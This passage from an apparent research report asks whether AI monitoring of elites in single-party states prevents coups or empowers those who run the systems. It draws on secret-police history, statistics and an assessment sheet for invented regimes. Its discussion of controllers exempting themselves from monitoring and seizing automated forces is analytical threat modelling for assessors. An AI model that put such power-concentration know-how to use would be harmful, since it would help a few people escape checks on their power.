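Only one of these studies counts coups, and it does not measure surveillance. The studies of surveillance do not directly measure how closely a ruler watches his elite. Only one of the six ratings that Frantz and her co-authors used concerns monitoring, and it covers political content on social media, which would not affect a general who never posts. Belarus, whose secret police is still called the KGB, scores lower on average in their index than Namibia. A regime that bugged every minister's office but left the internet open would get a low score.

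Data on AI adoption have a similar gap, because a city's purchase of a policing system does not show whether the ruler uses it on his colleagues. Talgatova (2026) points out in *Information Control in Autocracies* that managing threats from the elite requires credible information about the elite's intentions, whereas managing threats from below requires information about the public. Datasets also differ in what they count as adoption. Greitens (2020) counted places that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms for policing and public security between 2008 and 2019. The platform had to combine and analyse data, so buying cameras alone did not count. Other studies use a lower threshold, so two datasets may disagree about whether a country has adopted the technology at all.

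Expert ratings have further problems. Experts may know how a crisis ended when they rate the year in which it happened. After protesters overthrew Tunisia's president in January 2011, the country's digital repression score for that year dropped sharply, and a careless analyst could have concluded that low repression caused his fall. Frantz and her co-authors therefore used the previous year's score. Their index also correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.25) with three outside sources on internet shutdowns and filtering, and two of those sources hardly agreed with each other. One reason may be that some sources count local shutdowns while experts rate the country as a whole. The index's six ratings agree closely with one another, but that could be partly because experts who think of a regime as repressive give it high scores on everything.

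Elite unity is probably even harder to rate. Outsiders can test whether a website is blocked, but they rarely know what politburo members say in private. An expert who sees no public disagreement may record high cohesion just before a coup. If surveillance also makes elites better at hiding their disagreements, the error will grow as surveillance spreads, and measured unity will rise even if officials dislike the ruler as much as before.

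The rarity of coups limits what better measures alone could show. The five single-party regimes still in power in 2017 had a combined 85 years in office from 2001 to 2017, and no coup removed a ruler. At the earlier estimate of about 1.5 successful coups per hundred years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 28 per cent, or 53 per cent if surveillance had halved the risk. So the absence of coups is only about twice as likely if surveillance halved the risk as if it had no effect, and the sample is also biased because it includes only regimes that survived.

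Counting failed attempts would provide more cases, but plots that surveillance deters or stops early rarely appear in the data. The available evidence gives an assessor little reason to lower the starting estimate of three coup attempts per hundred years just because a regime scores high on digital repression.

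## What past regimes show about security services and elite plots

Secret police forces watched generals and ministers long before governments had digital tools, so their history covers the surveillance of elites, which indexes of digital repression leave out. The evidence that this surveillance protects a regime comes mainly from comparisons across many countries, while the evidence that it empowers those who carry it out comes from individual cases, because nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of security chiefs who turned on their rulers.

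### Soviet-backed regimes and their armies

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the Western powers both armed and advised friendly dictatorships, but they gave different advice about how to control an army. Comparing their clients helps separate the effect of coup prevention from the effect of foreign support in general. In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (*World Politics*, 2020), Casey used a dataset of all autocratic client regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, while sponsorship by the United States, France or the United Kingdom was not associated with a regime's survival. Casey attributes this reduction to the coup-prevention methods that the Soviet Union imposed on its clients.

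In the Democracy Paradox interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), Casey says that dictatorships with a foreign sponsor lasted slightly longer on average than those without one, but that Soviet clients accounted for the whole difference. Western clients lasted about as long as regimes with no sponsor. He says the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime, whereas coups against American-backed ones were common.

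American advisers tried to make allied armies professional, autonomous and, in theory, non-political. Casey argues that this gave fragile dictatorships a powerful rival. The Soviet Union instead helped its clients put the army under the ruling party's control, as it had done at home. In the Soviet forces, political officers reported to the party, while the KGB kept its own people in the same units. *The Shield & Sword of the State?* (Choulis 2021) reports that KGB personnel served down to company level, and that one serviceman in three was an informer in some branches of the Red Army. A general who wanted to plot had to evade two groups of observers outside his command.

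President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam also coup-proofed his regime, against the wishes of his patron, the United States. He gave sensitive commands to political allies and built up a paramilitary force and several overlapping intelligence agencies. In November 1960, American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, but the paramilitaries held them off until loyal troops arrived. Diem then purged more officers, and in 1963 the army removed him with American support. Several more changes of regime followed within a few years.

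Choulis tested the effect of secret police more directly, by recording which autocracies had them between 1946 and 2018. Those that did were less likely to face a coup attempt. He argues that secret police can intervene while officers are still planning. In Greece in 1973, for example, the military government's secret police uncovered a plot by naval officers and arrested them before they could act. Matthews found a similar pattern for political officers, so both ways of watching an army from inside seem to prevent coup attempts.

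These findings are the strongest historical support for the monitoring argument, but other explanations are possible. Regimes that come out of violent revolutions tend to last much longer than others, and some Soviet clients began that way, including Angola and Mozambique, the only two in sub-Saharan Africa that outlived the Cold War. A revolutionary party that built its own army might have had few coups even without Soviet advice. A secret police force may also be a sign that the ruler is already strong. The methods also did not prevent every coup attempt. In May 1989, Ethiopian generals tried and failed to overthrow Mengistu Haile Mariam, a Soviet ally.

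More importantly for a ruler, Casey's study concerns the survival of regimes, not of their leaders. Party colleagues removed Antonín Novotný as leader of the Czechoslovak party in 1968 and Walter Ulbricht as leader of the East German party in 1971. Methods that kept the army out of politics did little to protect either man.

### East Germany, October 1989

East Germany is a hard test for the monitoring argument because few states have watched their people so closely. Choulis notes that the Stasi had informers in the ministries, the armed forces and its own ranks. It also knew a good deal about the party's top leaders, though it was not supposed to spy on them, because it supplied their bodyguards and ran the guarded settlement where they lived.

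By October 1989, thousands of people were leaving East Germany through neighbouring countries. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. Egon Krenz, the party secretary responsible for security, and Günter Schabowski, the party chief in Berlin, began looking for support to remove the leader, Erich Honecker. One of their allies told Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow what they intended. Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi since 1957 and sat in the Politburo, sided with them.

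When the Politburo met on 17 October, Prime Minister Willi Stoph proposed that it dismiss Honecker. Nobody defended Honecker, and he voted for his own removal to make the decision unanimous. The Central Committee replaced him with Krenz the next day.

The party voted Honecker out, so this counts as insider removal but not as a coup. Mielke's role makes that distinction less clear. Participants later said he had made sure that the guards near the meeting room were reliable, in case Honecker called for help. He also reportedly told Honecker during the meeting that he had compromising material on him, and investigators later found a case of files about Honecker's past in Mielke's office. There is no good evidence that the threat changed any votes.

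Mielke, the head of the secret police, may have helped the plotters most by not telling Honecker about them. They had to approach colleagues one at a time over several days, and a single report to Honecker could have let him dismiss Krenz or postpone the meeting. They needed 11 of the 21 full Politburo members, and approaching that many would have been much riskier without Mielke on their side.

It is harder to say whether they could have won without him. Most of the Politburo had lost confidence in Honecker, and Gorbachev did not want to save him. Mielke resembles the competent adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model, who reports plots that would fail but joins one that would succeed. If the comparison holds, Mielke was loyal only as long as Honecker looked safe, and Honecker could not have known this beforehand.

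Mielke did not gain much either. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, he lost his ministry the same month, and Krenz lost power in December. As security chief, Mielke could help decide who led the party, but his files did not help him stop the crowds.

### Iraq, June 1973

In Baghdad, the security chief Nadhim Kzar used force and acted without the party. He ran the General Security Directorate, the main internal secret police of the Ba'athist regime that had seized power in 1968. His agency hunted communists, Kurdish opponents and suspect members of the ruling party, and had a reputation for torture. His case is the closest historical match to the fear that whoever runs surveillance will use it as cover for a coup.

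The usual account, given here, relies heavily on a government that had every reason to shape it. Kzar planned to have President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein, killed at Baghdad airport on 30 June 1973, when al-Bakr was due back from a visit to Eastern Europe and Saddam was expected to meet him. Kzar had already lured the ministers of defence and the interior into a trap and taken them hostage. They had succeeded the two men al-Bakr dismissed in 1970 and 1971.

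The president's plane was late. Kzar's men at the airport apparently concluded that someone had discovered the plot, and they abandoned it. Kzar fled towards Iran with his hostages, but government forces caught him. The defence minister died and the interior minister was wounded. Within about a week, the regime had executed Kzar and many of his associates.

Surveillance did not stop Kzar, and al-Bakr survived because his flight was delayed. If the usual account is right, the plot stayed secret until the day itself, as one would expect when the chief plotter ran the agency most likely to uncover it. But Kzar's failure also suggests how little force a security chief commands. He had agents, prison cells and files, and he could take two ministers prisoner, but he had no tanks and no popular general beside him. Even if he had killed al-Bakr and Saddam, he would have needed the army and the party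 to accept a feared policeman as the winner. Singh's account of coups suggests that many officers would have waited, or joined whoever opposed him. Without machines that could hold the capital for him, a security chief like Kzar is a serious threat to the ruler's life but a much smaller one to the regime.

Saddam came out of the affair stronger. The regime jailed one of his main rivals in the party, Abd al-Khaliq al-Samarrai, for alleged involvement, and Saddam reorganised the security services, which later became the set of competing agencies that Greitens describes. Some writers have suspected that he knew of the plot in advance and let it run, but no public evidence settles this. Such suspicion is typical of regimes where the people who investigate a plot also gain from it.

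### Kazakhstan, 2021–2022

Kazakhstan is a useful case because it combines modern spyware, a divided leadership and a security chief convicted of trying to seize power. It is not a single-party state, since several parties hold seats in its parliament, but one party dominates.

In July 2021, Amnesty International and a group of news organisations published findings from a leaked list of phone numbers. They believed that government clients of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, had selected the numbers as possible targets. The list included numbers for Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and his prime minister. NSO disputed what the list meant. A number's presence on it did not show that the phone was infected, and the reporting did not establish which agency, or even which country, had chosen Tokayev's number.

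Protests over fuel prices began in Kazakhstan on 2 January 2022 and turned violent in Almaty, the largest city. On 5 January President Tokayev dismissed Karim Massimov, the head of the National Security Committee, the country's successor to the KGB. He also replaced his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, as chairman of the Security Council, a post Nazarbayev had kept after leaving the presidency in 2019. Security officers arrested Massimov the next day. More than 2,000 troops from a Russian-led alliance arrived to guard key sites, and over 200 people died in the unrest. In April 2023 a court sentenced Massimov to 18 years for treason, an attempt to seize power and abuse of office.

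The public evidence doesn't support a single story in which Massimov spied on Tokayev and then tried to overthrow him. Nobody has shown that Massimov's agency chose Tokayev's number, and the trial was closed, so outsiders can't check what the court heard. Tokayev said that some local security chiefs abandoned their buildings during the unrest and left weapons and secret documents behind, but treachery or panic could explain that equally well.

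The case is better documented on loyalty. Massimov had been an ally of Nazarbayev, Tokayev's predecessor. For almost three years, the service legally answered to Tokayev while Nazarbayev headed the body that oversaw security policy. A service that answers to two leaders can fail one of them without openly rebelling. Tokayev's request for foreign troops suggests that he was unsure whether his own forces would protect him, though he also said that he faced an armed attack from abroad. The troops gave him guards who had no stake in disputes among the Kazakh elite. Rulers with automated guards might turn to a foreign supplier for the same reason.

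### Vietnam, 2016–2026

Vietnam is the clearest recent example of a security minister in a single-party state becoming the top leader lawfully, without a coup attempt, after investigations had removed many of his superiors and peers.

To Lam became Vietnam's minister of public security in 2016. According to The Straits Times' *From top cop to reformist, Vietnam's To Lam cements his grip*, he was a key enforcer of the anti-corruption drive that the party leader, Nguyen Phu Trong, launched the following year. The drive led to the dismissal of hundreds of officials. Two state presidents resigned in 2023 and 2024, and the head of parliament lost his post. Lam became president in May 2024, then took over as party leader in August after Trong died in July.

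At first he gave up the presidency, handing it to Luong Cuong, an army general, on 22 October 2024. Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) noted that this left Vietnam as the only communist state that still separated the presidency from the party leadership. Several officials told Reuters that Lam gave up the presidency reluctantly, which suggests that other groups in the party could still make him compromise.

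That check did not last. In January 2026 the Central Committee's 180 members unanimously re-elected Lam (AP, *Vietnam Leader To Lam Consolidates Power with Reelection as Country Targets 10% Growth*, 2026). Cuong and the prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, lost their seats on the committee, according to The Business Times' *To Lam retains Vietnam’s top job in pivotal leadership refresh* (2026). By late July the state press was calling Lam both general secretary and state president (for example, Viet Nam News, *Top leader urges unified action to implement Party Central Committee’s strategic decisions*, 2026). He still held both titles on 23 November, when he presented Cuong and Chinh with their retirement decisions (VietNamNet, *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials*, 2026).

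Lam's succession was legal because every step went through a party or state body and Trong died in office. Calling it capture would require evidence that Lam controlled the state while Trong was still nominally in charge, or that he used his ministry's files to force the committee's choice. The public record contains no evidence of either. Trong himself wanted and led the campaign, and he had removed powerful rivals before Lam became prominent.

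Still, the case shows how an investigator can gain from files that are entirely accurate. Where corruption is common, a minister can bring down rivals without framing them if he can influence who gets investigated first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of senior officials have committed an offence serious enough to end their careers. A minister with 20 rivals could expect to find real offences by 12 of them, while his allies, who are just as likely to be guilty, are never investigated. Rival analysts who checked the evidence would find nothing wrong with it. To detect the bias, they would have to compare the cases the ministry pursued with those it left alone. AI would make such offences easier to find, so the choice of whom to investigate would matter more.

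The army is the main remaining counterweight. AP reports that Lam's expansion of police powers has intensified an old rivalry with the military, which has large business interests and leads the party's conservative wing. The police can investigate officials but do not command army divisions. Lam's career also gives him good reason to watch closely whoever runs the ministry now. His immediate successor as minister was one of his former deputies.

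### Files, force and outcomes

The table compares the cases. In the Soviet-backed regimes, it describes the typical arrangement, from which individual countries departed.

| Case | Who was watched | Who controlled the files | Who commanded force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-backed regimes | The army, among others | Party and secret police, through separate channels | Army officers under party supervision | No regime fell to its military |
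| East Germany, 1989 | Society and the state; leaders through their guards and staff | The Stasi chief | The Stasi chief had guards; the army had its own minister | The Politburo voted the leader out |
| Iraq, 1973 | Opponents, and suspects inside the party | The security chief | He had armed agents but not the army | An assassination plot and coup attempt failed |
| Kazakhstan, 2021–2022 | Possibly the president and prime minister | Unknown | The security chief had special units; the president also had foreign troops | The president dismissed the chief, and a court convicted him |
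| Vietnam, 2016–2026 | Officials suspected of corruption | The ministry and party inspectors | Separate ministries ran the police and the army | Party bodies elected the former minister |

Nobody in these cases took power with files alone. Mielke and Lam had the support of party bodies, while Kzar had neither the party nor the army behind him and failed within a day. In a single-party regime at today's level of automation, an assessor should therefore worry most about a security chief with allies in the politburo, because a majority there can remove the ruler without force. If the rest of the elite hates the chief, the main danger is that he will assassinate the ruler.

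These cases can't be used to estimate how often security chiefs turn on their rulers, because betrayals are much easier to find in history books than chiefs who served quietly until they retired. To estimate a rate, researchers would also have to count the years in which a chief could have acted and didn't. Suppose a full search covered 20 single-party regimes for 30 years each and found five chiefs who moved against their rulers. That would be about 0.8 per cent a year, far below the 5 per cent at which controllers made the ruler worse off in the earlier calculation. But chiefs in past regimes had no automated forces, and most could not hope to win alone, so their restraint is a poor guide to what a chief with such forces would do.

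### What does not carry over to automated systems

Secret policemen have had strong reasons to stay loyal that engineers lack. Choulis cites research by Scharpf and Gläßel, who found that such forces tend to recruit underachievers, who have few prospects elsewhere and must work hard to please the regime. Their violence also ties them to the regime, because its opponents will want revenge if it falls. A database engineer has usually not committed such violence and can find another job. Replacing informers and interrogators with software would therefore remove many people who might reveal a plot and many who would have defended the ruler to save themselves.

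The Soviet method also relied on two human hierarchies, the political officers and the KGB, that could catch each other's lies. A political officer who ignored a disloyal colonel risked having the KGB report them both. That check would weaken if both hierarchies used the same software and data, and the record of Soviet-backed regimes would then be a poor guide to how well monitoring worked.

The Stasi kept its records on paper, and thousands of people wrote, copied and fetched them. A chief who wanted everything on a colleague had to involve some of those people, whereas with a searchable system he could find it from his desk.

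Human hesitation also mattered. In Iraq, Kzar's men gave up because a plane was late. In East Germany, if Honecker had called his guards, they would have had to decide whether he was still their leader. Machines would have acted without hesitation, which might have favoured both men.

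## How to test the two arguments

Most rulers of single-party states would go ten years without a coup even if they had no AI monitoring system. An outsider can therefore learn very little about whether such a system prevents coups from one ruler who buys it and has no coup for the next ten years, though that ruler may credit the system.

### Why years without a coup decide little

Suppose 15 single-party regimes start using AI to monitor their elites, and a researcher follows them for ten years. If the yearly risk of a successful coup stays at 1 per cent, the chance of no successful coup in those 150 regime-years is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. If AI halves the risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 47 per cent, only about twice as high. A researcher who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, and then saw no successful coups, should be about 68 per cent confident that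 AI halves the risk.

Each further regime-year without a coup multiplies that ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. To reach a ratio of twenty to one, which most people would consider fairly strong evidence, the researcher would need about 595 regime-years without a coup. That would take 40 years with 15 regimes, or 119 years with only the five single-party regimes that were in power in 2017. Even if AI halves the risk, the chance of 595 regime-years without a coup is only 5 per cent. A single coup in the first decade would bring the ratio back to almost one to one.

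The real risk may be higher or lower than 1 per cent. *Institutions Under Authoritarianism and Coup Attempts* (Rød 2012) found that one-party autocracies had a coup attempt in 4.5 per cent of country-years between 1950 and 2008, and a successful coup in 2.3 per cent. These rates are higher than the rough figures of 3 and 1.5 per cent given earlier for dominant-party regimes, probably because Rød's category includes parties that coup leaders set up after taking power. Zi Yang of Georgetown University, however, says military coups are almost nonexistent in communist countries because of the way their armies are commanded. The last row below uses an invented rate of 0.1 per cent for such regimes.

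| Yearly risk without AI | Chance of no coup in 150 regime-years | The same if AI halves the risk | Ratio | Quiet regime-years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (one-party autocracies) | 3% | 18% | 5.8 | about 256 |
| 1.5% (dominant-party regimes) | 10% | 32% | 3.1 | about 395 |
| 1% (illustration) | 22% | 47% | 2.1 | about 595 |
| 0.1% (communist regimes, invented) | 86% | 93% | 1.1 | about 6,000 |

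The safest regimes are therefore the hardest to learn from. Comparing regimes that monitor their elites with regimes that don't is no easier. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the annual rate of successful coups from 1 to 0.5 per cent, at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need about 4,700 regime-years in each group. Rød's data on every kind of autocracy over 59 years contain only 4,396 in total. Counting all coup attempts, including failed ones, would require far fewer, since detecting a fall from 4.5 to 2.25 per cent would take about 1,000 regime-years in each group.

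All these figures wrongly assume that every regime-year is independent and carries the same risk. Rød notes that coups cluster in time and space, and in his data the odds of an attempt fell by about 7 per cent for each additional year a regime's institutions had lasted. Late in 2018, The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) reported that the year was on track to be only the second in a century without a coup. The recent wave of coups in Africa began less than two years later.

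An extreme example shows how much clustering matters. Suppose coups happen only during a crisis that affects all 15 regimes, one decade in four has such a crisis, and each regime's yearly risk is then 4 per cent. The average risk is still 1 per cent. If AI halves the risk during a crisis, the chance of a decade without coups rises only from 75 to 76 per cent, because most decades without coups had no crisis. The researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from the 150 regime-years.

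Years without a coup also have explanations much older than AI. In June 1941, the German invasion overwhelmed the armies of Stalin, who had recently purged his officers and ignored warnings of the attack. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, recount that when a few Politburo members came uninvited to his country house, he seemed, by one account, to expect arrest, but nobody arrested him. Levitsky and Way argue that regimes born of violent social revolution, including those of the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam and Cuba, have unusually cohesive elites and loyal armed forces, and have destroyed rival centres of power. These regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the yearly rate of other autocracies.

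*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) reports, in a separate test in its supplement, that revolutionary regimes had about a 43 per cent lower risk of a coup attempt than other autocracies. That difference is nearly as large as the halving in the illustration. If revolutionary regimes were the first to adopt elite monitoring, a study that ignored their origins could wrongly attribute most of the difference to AI. The paper's result for regime breakdown also depends heavily on a few countries. When Lachapelle and colleagues removed the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes, among them China, Vietnam and Cuba, and adjusted for regime type, the difference in breakdown between revolutionary and other regimes was no longer statistically significant. Any study of AI in single-party states will rely on some of the same countries, so it should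 also report its results with each of them left out in turn.

### Observations that would separate the arguments

Asking who plots, and how, is more useful than counting coups, because a single total can hide differences between types of coup. In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth separate reshuffling attempts, which aim to replace the leader but keep the regime, from attempts at regime change. In their data on 118 countries from 1946 to 2010, having a party that supports the regime was associated with a fall in the yearly risk of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9 to 1.9 per cent. It was not associated with a meaningful difference in attempts at regime change, which were 62 per cent of all coup attempts. AI could likewise stop one group of plotters while helping another, and leave the total unchanged.

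The table lists the observations we would expect under each argument. The last column gives those that fit both and so don't favor either.

| What to observe | Monitoring argument | Concentration argument | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled plots | Services stop plots early, including plots by controllers | Services stop ordinary plots but rarely those of controllers | Fewer recorded plots and attempts |
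| Size of plotting groups | A successful seizure still takes dozens of people | A handful of people carry out a successful seizure | Small groups among foiled plots, since early arrests catch few people |
| Rank of plotters | Plots become rarer at every rank | Security chiefs and technical officials replace field commanders as leaders | Fewer generals and colonels lead plots |
| Role of controllers | They report plots and seldom lead them | They lead a larger share of plots than their numbers would suggest | The ruler promotes them |
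| Purges of technical staff | Rare, and mostly after the system misses a plot | Frequent, especially once a system is finished | Dismissals for corruption |
| Duplicate systems | The ruler merges systems to get better data | The ruler pays to keep systems apart | Two complete systems, which also catch more ordinary plotters |
| Speed of leadership changes | Rulers leave on schedule or die in office | Rulers fall within hours, with no visible unrest or troop movements | A long reign |

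The best test is probably how often controllers lead plots. Suppose controllers hold 5 per cent of senior posts and lead two of the five plots that come to light. If controllers are no more likely than other senior officials to lead a plot, the chance of exactly two is about 2 per cent. If they lead 40 per cent of all plots, it is about 35 per cent. Five well-documented plots would therefore favour the concentration argument by about sixteen to one, far stronger evidence than a quiet decade. But the calculation assumes that every plot is equally likely to come to light. Controllers can hide their own plots, and a ruler who wants to remove a security chief can falsely accuse him of leading one.

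Records of coup leaders' ranks give a baseline from before AI. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them. High-ranking officers were the largest group, but middle and lower ranks accounted for a substantial share. A researcher would have to add whether each leader had access to surveillance or command systems, because a major with such access may matter more than a general without it.

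Foiled plots are harder to count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026, so about a quarter of its events never became attempts. A rise in that share would suggest that security services were finding plots earlier. But the labels can change. The Cline Center has reclassified a Brazilian case of December 2022 from an attempt to a conspiracy, and in February 2026 it replaced a week-old version of the data because of one wrong "conspiracy" label. One label hardly affects the worldwide share, but it can matter in a small group. If a group of single-party regimes had four conspiracies and one attempt, relabelling one conspiracy as an attempt would cut the share from 80 to 60 per cent. Powell and Thyne, who leave plots out, announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions to their data were coming, so a researcher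 should repeat any test on the new version.

If a ruler purges engineers or builds duplicate systems, that is evidence of what he fears. He knows more than outsiders do, but he may be mistaken or deliberately misled. The speed of a leadership change is weak evidence by itself, because a party can also remove a leader quickly without AI, as when Honecker lost his post at a single Politburo meeting. A sudden fall would support the concentration argument much more strongly if investigators found that someone else had taken command of the automated guards beforehand.

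### Designs for collecting the evidence

If a ruler extends elite monitoring to one province or military region at a time, researchers could test its effects the way Xu tested those of police surveillance in Chinese counties. Coups target the national government, so they can't be the outcome measured in each region, but researchers could count dismissals, early retirements and reported plots. The main source of bias is that the ruler chooses the order. If he starts where he trusts officials least, monitoring will seem to cause disloyalty.

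Matching and placebo tests would help with this. *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* uses matching, which compares cases that were similar beforehand in such things as income, growth and time since the last coup. Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as a private quarrel between the ruler and a governor. A placebo test looks for an effect where there should be none, as Timoneda and colleagues did with civil wars and failed assassinations. For elite monitoring, researchers could similarly check whether dismissals changed before the system was switched on.

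Rulers may buy surveillance straight after a coup attempt, which also makes whole regimes harder to compare. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga argues that both failed and successful coups temporarily reduce the elite's ability to coordinate against a ruler. A ruler who bought a system then would be safer for a while even if the system never worked. Researchers should therefore compare him with rulers who survived similar attempts and did not buy surveillance. They should also model coup attempts and successes in separate steps, as *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts* does.

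Within one regime, researchers could compare agencies that the AI system monitors with agencies that it exempts. If the army is under surveillance and the ruler's guard is not, plots should shift towards the guard. The main bias is that plots are more likely to be detected in monitored agencies. Suppose each agency has ten plots, and investigators find eight in the army but only three in the guard. The army will look less loyal even though both had the same number of plots. Researchers could reduce the bias by counting only open coup attempts, which are hard to hide, but there would be very few of them.

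Procurement records can show whether two agencies use the same supplier, who has the contract to install updates, and whether the ruler pays for duplicates. These are among the facts an assessor most needs, and they are often easier to find than evidence of a plot. The main bias in these records comes from secrecy. A city may publish a tender for street cameras while the leadership's guard buys its systems without one, so the published record will make the regime look more open and more divided than it is.

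Trial documents can show how investigators discovered a plot, how many people took part and what access they had, but the winning side writes them. Prosecutors have reason to exaggerate a conspiracy if the ruler wants a wide purge, and to credit the surveillance system even if a driver revealed the plot. Dates and equipment records may be more reliable than confessions, because a prosecutor gains less by inventing them. Defectors can describe what no court would publish, such as whether the security chief's own phone was exempt from surveillance. But people who flee have usually lost a struggle or broken with the regime, and a foreign government may reward them for an alarming story. An account is more convincing if several people who left at different times, and have not met since, give the same details.

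Archives are probably the best source on who watched whom, but they usually open only after a regime falls, so they overrepresent regimes whose defences failed. Mielke's files on Honecker, for example, came to light only after both men had lost power. Departing officials also destroy records that incriminate them, and a controller could delete digital logs far more quickly than the Stasi could shred paper. Historians would learn most if they also looked for plots that surveillance stopped years before the regime collapsed.

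Researchers could also run simulations without waiting for real cases. They could give players the roles of ruler, generals and controllers, run the game many times, and change one rule at a time, such as whether the monitoring system covers the people who run it. The main bias comes from the rules, because the designer decides how likely the machines are to obey and what the consequences of a failed coup are. Players also don't risk prison. Bunn's reply to Sagan on nuclear guards showed that a small change in an assumption can reverse the result. Simulations are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for estimating how often coups would happen.

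No single research design is enough, but the designs have different biases, so agreement between them is stronger evidence. If procurement records, two independent defectors and a trial all indicated that the same office could update every automated force, an assessor could be fairly confident that it had that power. Researchers should also publish their predictions in advance, because someone who already believes either argument can interpret a quiet decade or a sudden purge to fit it afterwards.

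### An assessment sheet for one regime

Anyone who has to assess a regime before these studies are done can use the six-item sheet below, which is filled in for two invented single-party regimes. Both have automated police and guard units near the capital, though no state is known to have fielded such units. Regime A divides control of its systems, while one ministry runs all of Regime B's.

| Item | What to find out | Regime A: divided | Regime B: unified |
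|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group | Whose refusal would stop a seizure by controllers? | 12 people in three agencies | 4 people in one ministry |
| Command and update rights | Who can give orders, change the software or disable the machines? | Each agency for its own units; changes need a party body's consent | The minister and his chief engineer, for all units |
| Exemption of controllers | Does the monitoring cover those who run it? | Yes, a separate party office watches them | No, the minister is exempt |
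| Independent information | Who else can tell the ruler that a report is wrong? | Two agencies with their own data | Nobody |
| Purge expectations | What happened to earlier controllers? | The ruler moved them to other posts | He arrested the last two ministers |
| Remaining human forces | Which troops could resist, and how soon? | Two brigades near the capital, under rival commanders | One small garrison; other troops are a day away |

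We can turn this into a verdict with the earlier formula for the ruler's yearly risk. Suppose the ordinary elite in each regime has 40 groups that could act, each with a 1 per cent chance of trying in a year. The system misses 2 per cent of their plots, and half of the missed plots succeed, so these groups add 0.4 per cent to the ruler's yearly risk.

In Regime A, three groups of controllers each have a 1 per cent chance a year of trying to seize power. If each plot involves 12 people, and each person has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, a plot stays secret about 7 per cent of the time. If half the secret plots succeed, controllers add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of the ruler losing power, bringing it to 0.5 per cent. That is below the 1.5 per cent assumed before AI, so the monitoring argument is stronger there.

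In Regime B, two groups of controllers expect a purge, and each has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup in a given year. Only three of a plot's four members risk detection, so it stays secret about 51 per cent of the time. If half of the secret plots succeed, controllers add about 2.6 percentage points to the ruler's annual risk of being overthrown, bringing it to about 3 per cent, and the concentration argument is stronger. But the ruler still has about a 74 per cent chance of surviving the next ten years, so ten years without a successful coup would not refute that conclusion.

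The next table shows how new facts would change the totals. A verdict reverses when the total crosses 1.5 per cent.

| New fact | Yearly risk | Does the verdict reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| A: one supplier can update all three systems, so 3 people are enough | 1.2% | No |
| A: controllers expect a purge, and each group's chance of trying rises to 5% | 0.9% | No |
| A: both of these | 4.2% | Yes |
| B: a separate agency has a 50% chance of detecting each of the four, including the minister | 0.7% | Yes |
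| B: controllers no longer expect a purge, and each group's chance of trying falls to 1% | 0.9% | Yes |
| B: two loyal brigades move near the capital, and a secret plot's chance of success falls to 10% | 0.9% | Yes |

With these numbers, two unfavorable findings would reverse the verdict on Regime A, and one favorable finding would reverse the verdict on Regime B. Different inputs could change those counts, but the table suggests what to check first. In Regime A, the assessor should check whether the three systems are as separate as they appear, because a shared supplier would make the ruler's safety depend on whether his controllers stay loyal. In Regime B, the assessor should find out whether anyone monitors the minister.

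The table covers only seizures by force. Even with two loyal brigades nearby, the ruler of Regime B would not be safe from capture unless he had a source of information that the minister didn't control.
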